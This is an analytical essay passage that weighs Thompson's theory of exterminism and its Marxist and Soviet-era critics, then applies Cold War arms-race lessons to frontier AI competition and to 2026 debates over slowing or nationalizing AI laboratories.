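In *Marxism and the Missiles*, Harman (1980) agreed with much of Thompson's description but thought Marx had already explained it. Marx used "alienation" for a situation in which people's own work creates a power that controls them. Workers' labor makes their employer richer and stronger, but the employer is not free either, because a firm that stops investing loses to firms that continue. Lenin and Bukharin extended the argument to states. As companies grew into giants tied to their governments, they expanded beyond national borders and needed armies and navies to protect their markets and factories abroad.

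Harman applied this to the Soviet Union too, which he considered state capitalist and called "USSR Ltd". In his account, each side had to develop any new weapon its rival might develop, even if both could see that the race would destroy them. This is almost the coordination-failure explanation in Marxist terms. It is a good reason to think exterminism was less new than Thompson believed, but it is little evidence that the compulsion came from capitalism.

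According to Binns (1983), who shared Harman's theory, many socialists concluded that the West had caused the new Cold War because they assumed that capitalism causes militarism and that only the West was capitalist. Thompson also assumed that only the West was capitalist, but he thought that East and West now had a common military structure. Binns thought the East was capitalist too, so he could still blame capitalism for the militarism of both sides.

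Harman and Thompson also disagreed about who could stop the race. Thompson considered exterminism "a human issue" rather than a class issue. Harman replied that people near the top of society would resist any movement that threatened their position, and that a stockbroker who opposed the bomb would have to support a movement that would destroy his profits. He thought the British peace movement had failed in the early 1960s because it could not disrupt anything the government needed. Russian and German workers and soldiers, by contrast, had helped end the First World War by refusing to endure it any longer.

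Raymond Williams, a Welsh critic and novelist, objected that Thompson's argument looked like technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by itself and society has to follow. Thompson had adapted Marx's remark that the hand mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam mill one with the industrial capitalist, and had asked what the missile factories would give. In *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament*, Williams asked who "gave us" the missile factories. Much of the basic physics had no military purpose, but governments chose to use it to build a bomb and paid for the work. They were fighting a total war, feared that the enemy might be building the same weapon, and were already bombing cities.

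Williams was clearly right about how the bomb began. But Thompson had conceded that every addition to the arsenals was somebody's choice. He argued that earlier choices limited later ones, as when each British prime minister inherited Chevaline from the last. Any of them could have canceled it, but the money already spent and the staff at Aldermaston made canceling harder than continuing.

### A war over the Third World

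In *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence*, the American writer Mike Davis (1982) argued that Thompson's causes, such as ambitious scientists and rival armed services, were too small and scattered to produce the effect he claimed, two entire societies addicted to weapons. He also argued that the theory could not explain why nuclear crises happened where they did. Davis listed six occasions on which the United States had moved toward using nuclear weapons: one each in Korea, Taiwan, Cuba and the Middle East, and two in Indochina. None was in Europe, where Thompson placed the center of the conflict.

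Davis saw the Cold War as a conflict between capitalism and the societies breaking away from it, mostly in the Third World. Revolutions broke out there without Soviet direction, and American pressure then pushed the Soviet Union into arming some of them. The United States wanted nuclear superiority to fight such revolutions without Soviet interference, a policy known as extended deterrence.

This gives a purpose to weapons that Thompson thought irrational. If a government only wants to deter an attack on its own cities, a few hundred warheads might be enough, and thousands more look like the result of inertia. But if it wants to send troops to the Persian Gulf and keep the Soviet army out, it needs to threaten Soviet forces at every level of a possible war. Eugene Rostow, who ran the American arms control agency under Reagan, testified that superiority should ideally let the United States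 use force "with comparative freedom".

Davis explains American nuclear planning better than Thompson does. He also gives capitalism a role that doesn't depend on arms makers' profits, because in his account the state is protecting a whole economic order. He is less convincing about Soviet weapons, because the Soviet Union also armed heavily against China, where there was no capitalist order to attack or defend. He also played down Europe too much when he wrote that it had seen no major war crisis since the Berlin airlift of 1948–49. American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin in October 1961.

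### Were the two sides really alike?

Roy and Zhores Medvedev, brothers and Soviet dissidents, objected to blaming both superpowers equally. In *The USSR and the Arms Race*, they argued that the Soviet arms industry influenced which weapons the state bought but had never controlled its long-term strategy. Soviet workers and factory directors would not lose their jobs if a plant switched to civilian production. Scientists would have welcomed the change, because secrecy denied them public credit, as it had kept Sergei Korolev unknown until his death. The Soviet armed services also competed with one another much less than the American ones. The brothers thought that successive American governments had been more provocative and less predictable.

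Current evidence supports about half of the Medvedevs' argument. Soviet leaders usually started new weapons in response to American ones, and Gorbachev was able to make cuts that many in the armed forces and industry disliked. But the Medvedevs underestimated the designers, as the twin missile programs of 1970 show. Directors also stood to lose from a switch to civilian work, since defense plants had first claim on materials and skilled labor.

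The American historian Jeffrey Herf, a critic of the peace movement, saw the opposite imbalance. Herf (1983) argued that real political conflicts drove the race, and that the Soviet Union had built up its forces in Europe while NATO did nothing comparable. Both he and the Medvedevs could be right about who moved first, because they considered the whole period since 1945 and he considered only recent years in Europe.

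### Was the Cold War "about itself"?

In a 1981 lecture, *Beyond the Cold War*, Thompson asked what the Cold War was now about and answered, "It is about itself." He meant that its original reasons mattered less than the habits and interests that had grown up around it.

Fred Halliday, a scholar of international relations, thought the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 had refuted this. He argued in *The Ends of Cold War* that the two blocs had really been fighting over which social system would prevail. Like Davis, he stressed the Third World, where more than 20 million people had died in over 140 conflicts since 1945, but he thought the central issue had always been the political and social system of Europe. In his view, the Cold War was ending because one system had collapsed, not because the two had grown alike or agreed on a truce.

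Thompson replied in an article also called *The Ends of Cold War*. He wrote that he had never predicted that the systems would converge or used the word "homology", Halliday's term for the similarity between the blocs. He said he had meant reciprocity, a historical process in which each side provoked the other to build weapons, strengthen internal security and control its allies. This was only partly fair to Halliday, since "isomorphism" means much the same as "homology" and Thompson had used it repeatedly in 1980. But Thompson accepted some of the criticism that exterminism described a process with a fixed outcome. He had written the essay before the mass peace movement arose, and thought that his more hopeful lecture had come closer to anticipating 1989.

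Tension between Russia and the United States fell sharply after Russia adopted capitalism. But the two have again become hostile nuclear powers, even though Russia has had private companies and a stock market since the 1990s. So the difference between their social systems cannot be the whole explanation for their conflict. This doesn't prove Thompson right either, because two large states can fear each other without any pressure from weapons laboratories.

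### After the Cold War

The nuclear war that Thompson expected by about 2000 did not happen. This counts against his theory, but less than it might seem to. Suppose exterminism implied a 70 percent chance of nuclear war between 1980 and 2000, and a rival theory implied 10 percent. Avoiding war was three times as likely under the rival theory (90 percent against 30). Someone who thought the two theories equally plausible in 1980 should still have given Thompson's a 25 percent chance in 2000.

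The Soviet exit from the race is more damaging to Thompson's theory because it bears on how exterminism was supposed to work. Thompson feared that the drift toward war was becoming irreversible and thought that rulers needed a permanent crisis. Gorbachev deliberately gave up the crisis, without a mass movement in his own country to force him. Thompson had noticed that Khrushchev once slowed the build-up from the same position, but he treated this as a brief exception. He also saw, perceptively, that few people in the Soviet bloc still believed the official ideology and that either side's economy might give way, but he expected such a breakdown to make war more likely.

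This is also a problem for Harman's version. He had warned that if a power relaxed, its allies might change sides and its clients might regain their independence, as happened to the Soviet Union in 1989. Gorbachev relaxed despite this danger, so it did not compel him to continue the arms race. Harman also called nuclear warheads integral to capitalism, but the United States has remained capitalist while cutting its stockpile by more than three-quarters since then.

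Thompson's claim about institutional momentum has held up better. At the start of 2014, long after the Cold War, about 1,800 nuclear weapons worldwide were still on high alert, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Russia also kept developing new missiles. *Russian nuclear forces, 2020* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020) lists 302 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, 220 of them for types that entered service in 1997 or later.

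But old missiles wear out, and a government that wants any deterrent has to replace them. Arms programs also need money to keep their momentum. *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) reports that financial trouble slowed Russia's modernization and, together with a 1991 treaty, sharply reduced the number of warheads it deployed.

China is the hardest case for the idea that weapons institutions always push for more weapons. It had weapons laboratories, an official ideology, a secretive bureaucracy and a fast-growing economy. Yet its stockpile grew only from 243 warheads in 1985, according to Wikipedia, to 260 in 2014, though it has grown quickly since. Thompson could have answered that exterminism requires two rivals of similar strength, and that China had no such rival. But then the main cause of an arms race would be the rivalry, not the laboratories.

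## What the historical cases suggest about competition in frontier AI

Soviet weapons laboratories had one customer, the state, while the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) sell to the public and depend on private investors. Lessons from Soviet missile programs therefore apply to these companies only by analogy, and some parts of the analogy hold much better than others.

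| Feature | Soviet bomb, missile and moon programs | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who started it | State leaders, often in response to the United States, and designers with powerful patrons | Mostly companies and their investors |
| Who pays | The state | Investors, lenders and customers |
| What the prize is | Security, prestige, contracts and promotion | Revenue, and an economic and military lead for the home country |
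| Who can stop it | A few Party leaders | Each company for itself, and each government for the companies it controls |
| What rivals can see | Very little | Released models, but little of what happens inside the laboratories |

### Who started it and who pays

Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, argues that companies first invested in AI for profit, because machines that could do mental work promised huge earnings. In this account, the argument that the United States must build such machines before China became prominent only in 2024, though a congressional committee was already urging the country to win "the AI race" in 2020. Some founders also had motives other than money. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015 largely because he did not trust Google's leaders with the technology.

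The history of frontier AI looks more like the American side of the Cold War arms race than the Soviet side. Evangelista found that American weapons usually began with researchers, while Soviet weapons usually began with orders from the leadership.

Frontier AI's finances are even less like anything in the Soviet Union. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 in preparation for selling shares to the public. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026) reported in *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025. Computing and infrastructure cost more than ten times its revenue in 2023 but only 48 percent of it in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and its commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion.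 Those commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

A company with such commitments has to keep growing, or at least keep persuading investors that it will. Glushko's bureau could lose the moon rocket's engine contract and carry on, because the armed forces kept paying it. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its AI research. He also found that a special class of shares lets the founders largely control the company, so investors have more influence through the money Anthropic needs than through their votes.

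Richardson's equations show why revenue might matter. A missile in a silo earns nothing, so its full cost adds to what Richardson called fatigue, whereas sales of an AI model can recover some of its cost. In the baseline case, where each country settled at 50 units, recovering three-tenths of the cost would cut fatigue from 1 to 0.7, and the race would never settle. If the revenue later stops, each country returns to 50 units rather than zero, because the two still react to each other. If the revenue continues but neither country reacts to the other, each settles at about 14. These numbers are invented, but they show how profit and rivalry could together produce a runaway race even if neither could do so alone.

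### What the American government wants

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies asked for a slowdown, and the American president refused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started the argument with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He blamed commercial incentives for encouraging a race to the bottom. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

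President Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Two weeks later, just after a summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that "we'll lose the race to China" under a moratorium or heavy regulation.

This is good evidence that national rivalry affects policy, but it doesn't fit the coordination-failure explanation perfectly. Stalin wanted a bomb because his rival already had one. Trump's reason for not slowing down was that the United States was "leading by a lot". A government that feared only falling behind should find it easiest to slow down when it is far ahead, so he seems to have wanted to keep an advantage as well as to avoid a danger. The lead may be smaller than he said. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026),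 in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at about 3 percent.

Trump also had a commercial reason. He said that governing AI with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Here the profits of American firms and the power of the American state are almost the same goal, so we can't tell from his statements which he would have chosen if they had conflicted.

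His position also changed. On November 20, a day after meeting Xi again, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

### What the Chinese government wants

China's public statements give a different impression. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slower development.

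Several observers think China's government cares more about using AI than about building the most powerful model. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writes that the government wants to spread AI through the economy in forms it can monitor and steer. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing wants influence abroad through cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

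The Cold War gives two reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. Public restraint may hide private plans, as it did when Velikhov dismissed Star Wars to reporters after Soviet leaders had approved large programs of their own. And Mao's China built few nuclear weapons mainly because it was poor. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes the direction of Chinese AI partly to constraints on the industry, so Chinese developers might prove more ambitious if the United States lifted its chip restrictions.

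Some Chinese companies already seem to have that ambition. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously, but not yet AI far beyond that level. Zhipu and its main competitors need to earn revenue, so the AI race has profit-seeking firms on both sides, unlike the Soviet-Chinese rivalry.

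### Who can stop, and who can see

Soviet leaders could end a weapons program by withdrawing their support, and the American government has shown that it can stop a company almost as abruptly. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. According to Garekar, it had to use export control law because the country had no AI safety law. But the American government has no such power over Chinese developers, just as the Politburo could not cancel American missiles.

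The companies have less power to stop than it might seem. Any of them could slow down alone, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told them to do so if they were worried. Amodei proposed three steps but committed to only one unilaterally, letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Limits on the pace of progress would need coordination among companies, and he warned that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult. Competition law exists largely to stop firms from agreeing to compete less. Soviet ministries faced no such law, but they still rarely cooperated.

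American voters can also object in a way that Soviet citizens could not. In a September poll that KSL reported, 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. In Richardson's terms, this opposition is a source of fatigue, and people with money in AI have been working to reduce it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a political fund, supported by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that raised more than $125 million in a year. The fund campaigns against AI rules partly by arguing that they would help China overtake the United States. Korolev and Glushko similarly cited American progress to argue for their own rockets.

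Rivals in AI can see much more of each other than the Cold War powers could. The United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb program until the 1953 test, whereas anyone can try a competitor's AI model on the day it comes out. This should reduce the kind of worst-case guessing that hurried both hydrogen bombs. It also lets customers and investors notice quickly when a company falls behind. But outsiders can't see some of what may matter most for safety, such as how far a laboratory has got in automating its own research. Amodei therefore wants evaluators to examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products.

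### Three readings of the AI race

People who accept these facts can still disagree about what drives the race. Some might think profit drives it and the Soviet cases are irrelevant. Others might think national rivalry drives it and profit is incidental. Still others might think profit started the race and funds it, but rivalry between states would keep it going if the profits disappeared. The table shows what each view predicts.

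| What happens | Profit drives it | State rivalry drives it | Profit pays, rivalry sustains it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company slows down | Competitors speed up to take its customers | The government pushes it or its competitors to keep the national lead | Competitors take its customers, and the government resists a general slowdown |
| AI loses money for years | Investors leave and the race mostly ends | Governments pay, with little loss of speed | The race slows sharply, then continues on public money |
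| The United States and China agree on limits that each can check | Companies keep racing unless the law stops them | The race slows in both countries | The race slows, but only if rules also bind the companies |

The history of the industry and most of the money in it support the profit reading. That reading is harder to reconcile with September 2026, when companies with a great deal to gain from AI asked for limits and a government refused them. If companies want to slow down but would lose too much by doing it alone, we would expect them to ask for rules that bind everyone and keep competing in the meantime, and several of them did.

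But such a request can also be good business. Companies that slow down together can spend less on computers without losing customers to one another, and strict rules may keep out newcomers. Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture" for this reason. Support for rules that restrict the leaders most would be more convincing evidence of fear. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, which would probably restrict Anthropic more than a smaller competitor. But Amodei also wanted to keep the chip restrictions, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

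We would learn more from how a company responds when a rival slows than from what it requests. Suppose a company rates the possible outcomes at 4 if both companies slow, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows alone. It will slow down once it trusts its rival to do the same. If racing alone is instead worth 4 and slowing together 3, the company will race whatever its rival does, and only enforcement can stop it. Outside evaluators might be enough in the first case, because they give the company a reason to trust its rival. The June ban could have been a small test of how competitors respond, but a couple of weeks is too short for a competitor to change its research plans, and Anthropic had not chosen to stop.

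The rivalry reading explains Trump's refusal well, but it doesn't explain who pays for frontier AI. Stalin gave the bomb first claim on the country's labor and materials, and Kennedy and Johnson paid for Apollo with taxes. The American government has mostly left the cost of frontier AI to investors. Its main safety measure in September was an agreement in which six companies promised to police themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A government that thought everything depended on winning would presumably want more control, but the American government may see no need to pay for a race that investors are already financing.

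A long period of losses would test whether frontier AI development depends on profit, but Anthropic's losses so far don't provide that test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of it came from an accounting change in the value of convertible notes. According to 虎嗅网, the company's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, about 4 percent of its revenue, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter. Osaji points out that open-weight models are hard to make money from, yet Chinese companies release them with help from state planning. This suggests that some development would continue despite poor profits, though these companies may expect to earn more later.

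The mixed reading fits the evidence best, although it has an unfair advantage because a theory with two causes can explain more than a theory with one. Direct evidence supports its claim that profit started the race and finances it. Its claim that states would take over rests mainly on the Cold War, which shows that governments can sustain a race without profit once they believe a rival threatens them. But Soviet leaders knew about the American bomb project for almost four years and did little, so a government that is aware of a rival might not spend what private investors now spend. Ferguson expects that less competition between the superpowers would also make the companies behave better. The first serious test of his prediction will come if the guardrails that Trump announced in November become real limits.

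### Is it a race at all?

Critics of the arms-race analogy object that a race needs a common goal, and that the United States and China may not have one. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) reports that some estimates put China's best models three to six months behind America's, but that China received 74.2 percent of the world's AI patents in 2024, compared with 12.1 percent for the United States. Neither figure shows which economy is getting more out of AI. The article also argues, as the AI Now Institute has, that talk of a Chinese threat has helped Silicon Valley resist regulation.

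This objection applies more to the word "race" than to the danger. China and the Soviet Union armed against each other in different ways, China with hidden factories and the Soviet Union with tank divisions, and still came close to war. Two countries can pursue different goals in AI and each feel that it can't safely slow down. But if China mainly wants its factories to use AI and other countries to adopt its models, an American slowdown at the frontier would hurt the United States less than Trump fears.

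AI developers may also not be caught in a trap at all. AI could bring new medicines and great wealth, so people might develop it just as quickly without competition because they think the benefits are worth the risk. In that case the dispute is about how large the risk is, and an agreement among rivals would not resolve it. But in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They have first-hand knowledge of the companies, but not of what governments would do.

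Mateusz questions whether the first country with sufficiently powerful AI could impose its will on the rest of the world, as advocates of racing often assume. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. If AI gives a large advantage but not a decisive one, both countries could take great risks in the race and still end up in a standoff much like the nuclear one. But past wars are a limited guide to a technology that might improve itself, and leaders who believe the winner will gain a decisive advantage will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

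*The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Katzke and Futerman that Mateusz discusses, argues that belief in a decisive prize is a reason not to race. If the first country to build a powerful enough AI system could dominate all the others, its rivals would have good reason to attack before it finished. In 1969 the Soviet Union considered, or at least threatened, a similar attack on China's nuclear sites.

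Mateusz's most practical warning is that Americans could start a real race by acting as if one already existed. A congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Garrison Lovely, whose Jacobin article blamed capitalism for making AI more dangerous, objected that the commission gave no evidence of a Chinese plan to do the same. The hydrogen bomb is a worrying precedent, because Soviet leaders acted on their own physicists' recommendation only after Truman had announced the American program.

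## Soviet precedents in arguments over nationalizing frontier AI

For people who think profit makes AI development dangerous, an obvious remedy is to take the laboratories out of private hands. The idea became prominent in American politics in 2026. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes President Trump as saying that he and Sanders had some economic ideas that "aren't that far apart". Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned other executives that their companies would be nationalized, according to Fortune (2026).

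### Four kinds of state control

"Nationalization" can mean anything from a government agency that builds AI models to a private company with government testers in the building.

| Arrangement | Who owns the laboratories | Who decides what they build | Closest historical case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full public ownership | The state | The state | Soviet design bureaus |
| A single state-directed project | The state, companies or both | One government authority | The Manhattan Project and Beria's Special Committee |
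| State contracts with private labs | Companies | Companies, with the state as a large customer | American missile contractors |
| Regulation with government staff inside | Companies | Companies, subject to a government veto | Soviet army inspectors, though the state owned those factories |

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue for full public ownership of the two companies if investors abandon them. They say the companies' founders distrusted corporate AI but then gave in to the same market incentives. Under their proposal, Congress would oversee the companies' research as it does the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run their data centers like water or power utilities. They expect cooperation to replace "perpetually dueling training runs", and would drop AGI as a goal.

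Senator Sanders's bill would leave the companies in existence but make them pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their stock into a public fund, and a seven-member commission would vote the shares. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, argues mainly that AI draws on the knowledge and creative work of millions of people and that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". Vice President Vance said Trump also supported giving Americans a stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. David Sacks called the senator's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*.

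The national-security argument is older and has little to do with profit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought startups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also feared that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous stage of development. He thought the government would not have to own the laboratories, because they could merge and work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also argues from security, saying China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

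State contracts are closest to what the United States already has. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the current trend "soft nationalization", in which companies stay private but the government gains more say over their models. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary system for companies to show the government new models before release. In September the administration announced an accord with the industry, and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A few days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

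Members of Congress have proposed stricter regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which is yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Representative Sara Jacobs defended the draft by saying "No industry gets to police itself" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

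### Which history the proposals use

Soviet experience is missing from the main arguments for state control. Aschenbrenner's chapter relies mostly on the Manhattan Project. It also cites Boeing's bombers and the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work. It does not mention the Soviet bomb project, although that was also a crash program to build an atomic bomb. Schneier and Sanders cite American public research in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power, along with public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. Senator Sanders cites the public investment funds of Norway and Alaska, which mainly invest oil money and do not develop weapons or anything like them.

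*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that rivals would sabotage an American attempt to dominate the world through AI, and compares the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence in the Cold War. The Soviet Union is relevant to this argument because it was a nuclear rival, not because it had nationalized its laboratories.

The Manhattan Project may also be a poor model for AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that AI could become a component of thousands of products, as most military technologies are. A government could then keep its weapons secret without controlling the whole industry behind them.

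### Merging three laboratories into one

Suppose three American labs and one foreign lab are racing to build the same powerful AI system. All four put in equal effort, and each lab's chance of finishing first equals its share of the total, so each starts with 25 percent. A lab that skips its safety tests doubles its effective effort. If one American lab does this, its chance rises to 40 percent, with 5 percentage points coming from each of the other three.

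The government then merges the American labs into a single project, which has a 75 percent chance of beating the foreign lab. If one of its three teams skips the tests, the chance rises only to 80 percent. The project gains nothing from the 10 points that the team would have taken from other American labs before the merger.

| Who skips the tests, and why | Chance with tests | Chance without | Gain |
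| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of three separate labs, to beat all the others | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| One team in the merged project, to beat the foreign lab | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| The same team, after the foreign lab triples its effort | 50% | 57% | 7 points |
| One team in the merged project, to have its design chosen | 33% | 50% | 17 points |

The merger removes two-thirds of the original incentive, along with the fear of losing customers and investors to another American company. The incentive to beat the foreign lab remains, and it grows if the foreign government responds with its own merger. Skipping every test would raise the project's chance of beating the foreign lab by 11 points, from 75 to 86 percent, before the foreign merger, and by 17 points, from 50 to 67 percent, after it.

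The last row of the table covers people inside the project. If the director will adopt only one team's design and prefers whichever is ready first, a team leader has slightly more to gain from skipping tests than the head of an independent lab did. A change of ownership alone would not remove this incentive, but a director could remove it by rewarding careful work.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, also reaches a mixed conclusion, without using numbers. Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much, since teams within it could still compete and regulation could slow separate companies too. It is unsure whether racing with China would increase. Pooling computers might give the United States a big enough lead to slow down safely, but China might pool its own. Competition can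 also make companies safer, because they look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. Rival teams inside one organization would probably do less of this, because they would have no public to impress.

### Would public ownership end the race?

The Soviet design bureaus are strong evidence that public ownership does not end domestic competition. The state owned Chelomei's and Yangel's bureaus, yet it paid both to develop nearly identical missiles. The Soviet bomb project had much less rivalry because one committee controlled the work and the resources. So a single authority seems to matter more than public ownership for limiting rivalry, and a government could create one through contracts, as NASA did for Apollo.

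Schneier and Sanders could point to the cooperation that built ARPANET, but Congress would have to keep refusing to fund duplicate projects, and its members have often protected weapons that bring work to their districts. The R Street Institute, which opposes nationalization, expects it to encourage cronyism and discourage new ideas. The Soviet designers' search for patrons fits the warning about cronyism. The loss of new ideas is less of an objection for someone who thinks AI is moving too fast, since it would slow the race. The rivalry between Soviet bureaus delayed the effort to land on the moon at least as much as it sped it up.

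Soviet history gives even less reason to expect nationalization to end racing between countries. The Soviet bomb is strong evidence that a country with no private arms makers will race against an armed rival. The rivalry between China and the Soviet Union is only moderately strong evidence that two countries would race if both nationalized their laboratories, because the two prepared against each other mainly by deploying troops and building hidden factories, and both also feared the United States.

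Whether nationalized laboratories would keep racing depends in large part on what the government wants from them. Schneier and Sanders want a public agency that makes useful products and gives up on AGI, and such an agency would have less reason to race. Aschenbrenner wants a government project largely so that democracies can win. A law that transferred the laboratories to the state could serve either aim. The president who took them over would have a large say in which, and Trump would probably choose to try to win.

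China doesn't seem eager to follow the Soviet example. The Cairo Review describes its policy as "state steering", in which the Communist Party influences private companies through rules, purchases and access to computers. Seizing the companies could drive away their engineers and weaken the competition that made the companies useful. If this is right, American nationalization would not match anything China has done, and could give Beijing a reason to tighten its own control.

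A project shared between governments, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines, would deal with the foreign rival more directly. The nuclear precedents are discouraging, even among allies. Soviet officials promised China a model bomb and then withheld it, and the United States stopped sharing most nuclear information with Britain in 1946, three years after the Quebec Agreement. China and Britain both built their own bombs. AI partners could perhaps do better by developing the system jointly from the start, so that neither relied on the other to hand it over.

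### Would it make AI safer?

The Mayak and R-16 disasters are fairly strong evidence that public ownership is not enough to make dangerous work safe, but only weak evidence that private companies would have done better, since few ran comparable programs.

The Soviet record is more useful for judging what happens when government staff work inside companies. The army's inspectors had wide powers to reject weapons, but they sometimes accepted defective ones because the army needed weapons. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the Commerce Department, which needs any particular model less than an army at war needs tanks. But their independence could weaken as the rest of the government came to depend on AI. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the National Security Agency was already using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

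Full public ownership would make this conflict worse, because the same government would build the models, use them and judge whether they were safe. Marshal Nedelin could ignore the R-16 missile's safety officers because he outranked them. A public AI laboratory would therefore need a regulator that its director could not overrule and that did not work to the laboratory's deadlines.

Private companies can weaken regulation in other ways. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim 2026) argued that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. The managers of a publicly owned laboratory would still have reasons to want weak rules, even without shareholders to protect, as Soviet factory managers did when they tried to hide their costs from inspectors.

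### Would it be easier to stop?

Gorbachev's exit from the arms race moderately supports the idea that a state can leave a race more easily when it owns the industry. But the defense industry kept at least one weapons program going, and most earlier Soviet leaders had the same power to stop and did not use it.

A government could also get that power without owning the laboratories. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary halt a dangerous model almost immediately, although Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. A government project might even be harder to stop than a private one. Forethought suggests that if the United States merged its laboratories to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment would be politically harder.

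Senator Sanders's plan has a different problem because it would give the public a share of the profits. A $7 trillion fund that paid out 5 percent a year would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If a slowdown cut the companies' value by a fifth, each payment would fall by about $200. Voters would then have a small financial reason to oppose the slowdown, a reason Soviet citizens never had when their government canceled a missile. In Richardson's terms, the payments would lower fatigue. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, does, however, direct the commissioners to promote public safety and workers' welfare, among other goals, so they could vote for a slowdown that reduced the dividend. But the president and Congress would choose the commissioners, and both would hear from voters about the payments.

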